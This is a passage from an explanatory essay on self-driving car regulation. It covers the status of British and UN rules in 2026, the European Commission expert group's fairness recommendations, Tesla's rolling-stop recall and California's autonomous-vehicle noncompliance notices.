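Numbers like these work well when everyone benefits from avoiding a crash. Suryana and colleagues point out that such numbers don't help when people's interests conflict, as when an AV is stuck behind a cyclist. A reaction time can't determine how long the passengers and the drivers behind should have to wait. The competent and careful driver presumably handles that situation well too, but nobody has quantified how long she would wait.

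### What is in force in late 2026

Neither the British principles nor the UN regulation is in force yet. The British government published its draft on 17 June 2026 and invited comments until 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament for approval in 2027. The careful and competent standard is already in the Act, but the ten principles could still change.

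A UN vehicle standards forum approved the global rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The binding regulation then went to the countries that signed the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. They have six months to object, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

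The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, which has its own version of the rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that this version takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. American regulators could therefore accept the careful driver as an international benchmark without yet requiring any car to meet it.

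### The European Commission's experts

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) contains 20 recommendations by an independent expert group for the European Commission. The group's chair was Jean-François Bonnefon, who led the surveys on self-sacrificing cars. The recommendations aren't law, but they start from fixed principles in the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity and justice.

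The group goes further than the German commission on equal treatment, because it wants cars to reduce existing inequalities in who gets hurt. Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the hours people spend on the road but 15% of the deaths. A regulator could require cars to give cyclists more room until that gap narrows, as long as the total harm to other road users doesn't rise. The group argues that this doesn't value cyclists' lives more highly, because it only corrects a disadvantage that human drivers help to create.

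The group would also allow extra caution around young children, whose movements are harder to predict. This seems compatible with the German ban on taking age into account, since the commission wanted cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people.

In a crash dilemma, the experts would accept whatever the car does if it had distributed risk fairly throughout the events leading up to the crash and nothing reasonable could have prevented the dilemma. They don't recommend a list of whom to save. After a crash involving the boy and the adult, an investigator would ask whether the car had approached the crossing at a sensible speed. That question is useful, but it doesn't settle whom the car should hit, so two carmakers could both follow the recommendations and sell cars that hit different people.

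The experts give users choices about their personal data but don't propose a personal ethics setting. They give local values a larger role, saying that the principles have to be discussed with the wider public and adapted to each context. This is closer to public justification than to the relativistic car, because a local majority could help interpret equality but couldn't vote to abandon it.

The group also treats traffic rules as "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". If a rule makes a car less safe, policymakers could change the rule, let a human decide whether to break it, or let the car break it and produce an explanation afterwards. Comfort and efficiency are not good enough reasons to break a rule. Waymo's detour across a double yellow line to get round a parked lorry would therefore need a safety reason or a change in the rule.

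### Rolling stops in the United States

American states write traffic laws, while NHTSA, the federal agency, can seek a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. If a car copies a common but unlawful manoeuvre, its maker can face action from both.

Tesla's recall of its rolling-stop feature shows how federal regulation works. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report, the feature let a car roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, but it recalled the software after meeting with NHTSA.

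Tesla's rolling-stop feature was probably more careful than many human drivers who roll through stops. It worked as Tesla had designed it, so the defect was in the design. The stated reason for the recall was that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a crash. A car's cameras can miss someone, so it would be a weak defence to say that there was nobody to hit. The feature was judged on safety, even though human drivers often do the same thing. It would also fail the British test, which excludes drivers who break traffic rules before anyone looks at how they drive.

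The recall doesn't mean that NHTSA will act against every unlawful habit. It stressed the human driver's responsibility when it addressed Tesla's "Mad Max" profile. When a car has no human driver, someone else has to be responsible, and California has chosen the manufacturer. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers like those who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the agency that issues its permits.

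Custom could still influence how officers use these notices. An officer who ignores a human driving at 74 mph in a 70 zone may ignore a robotaxi too. If a company noticed this, it could set its whole fleet to drive at 74. A human driver who gets a ticket may have been careless that day, but 50 notices about the same manoeuvre would give the department good reason to suspect the software.
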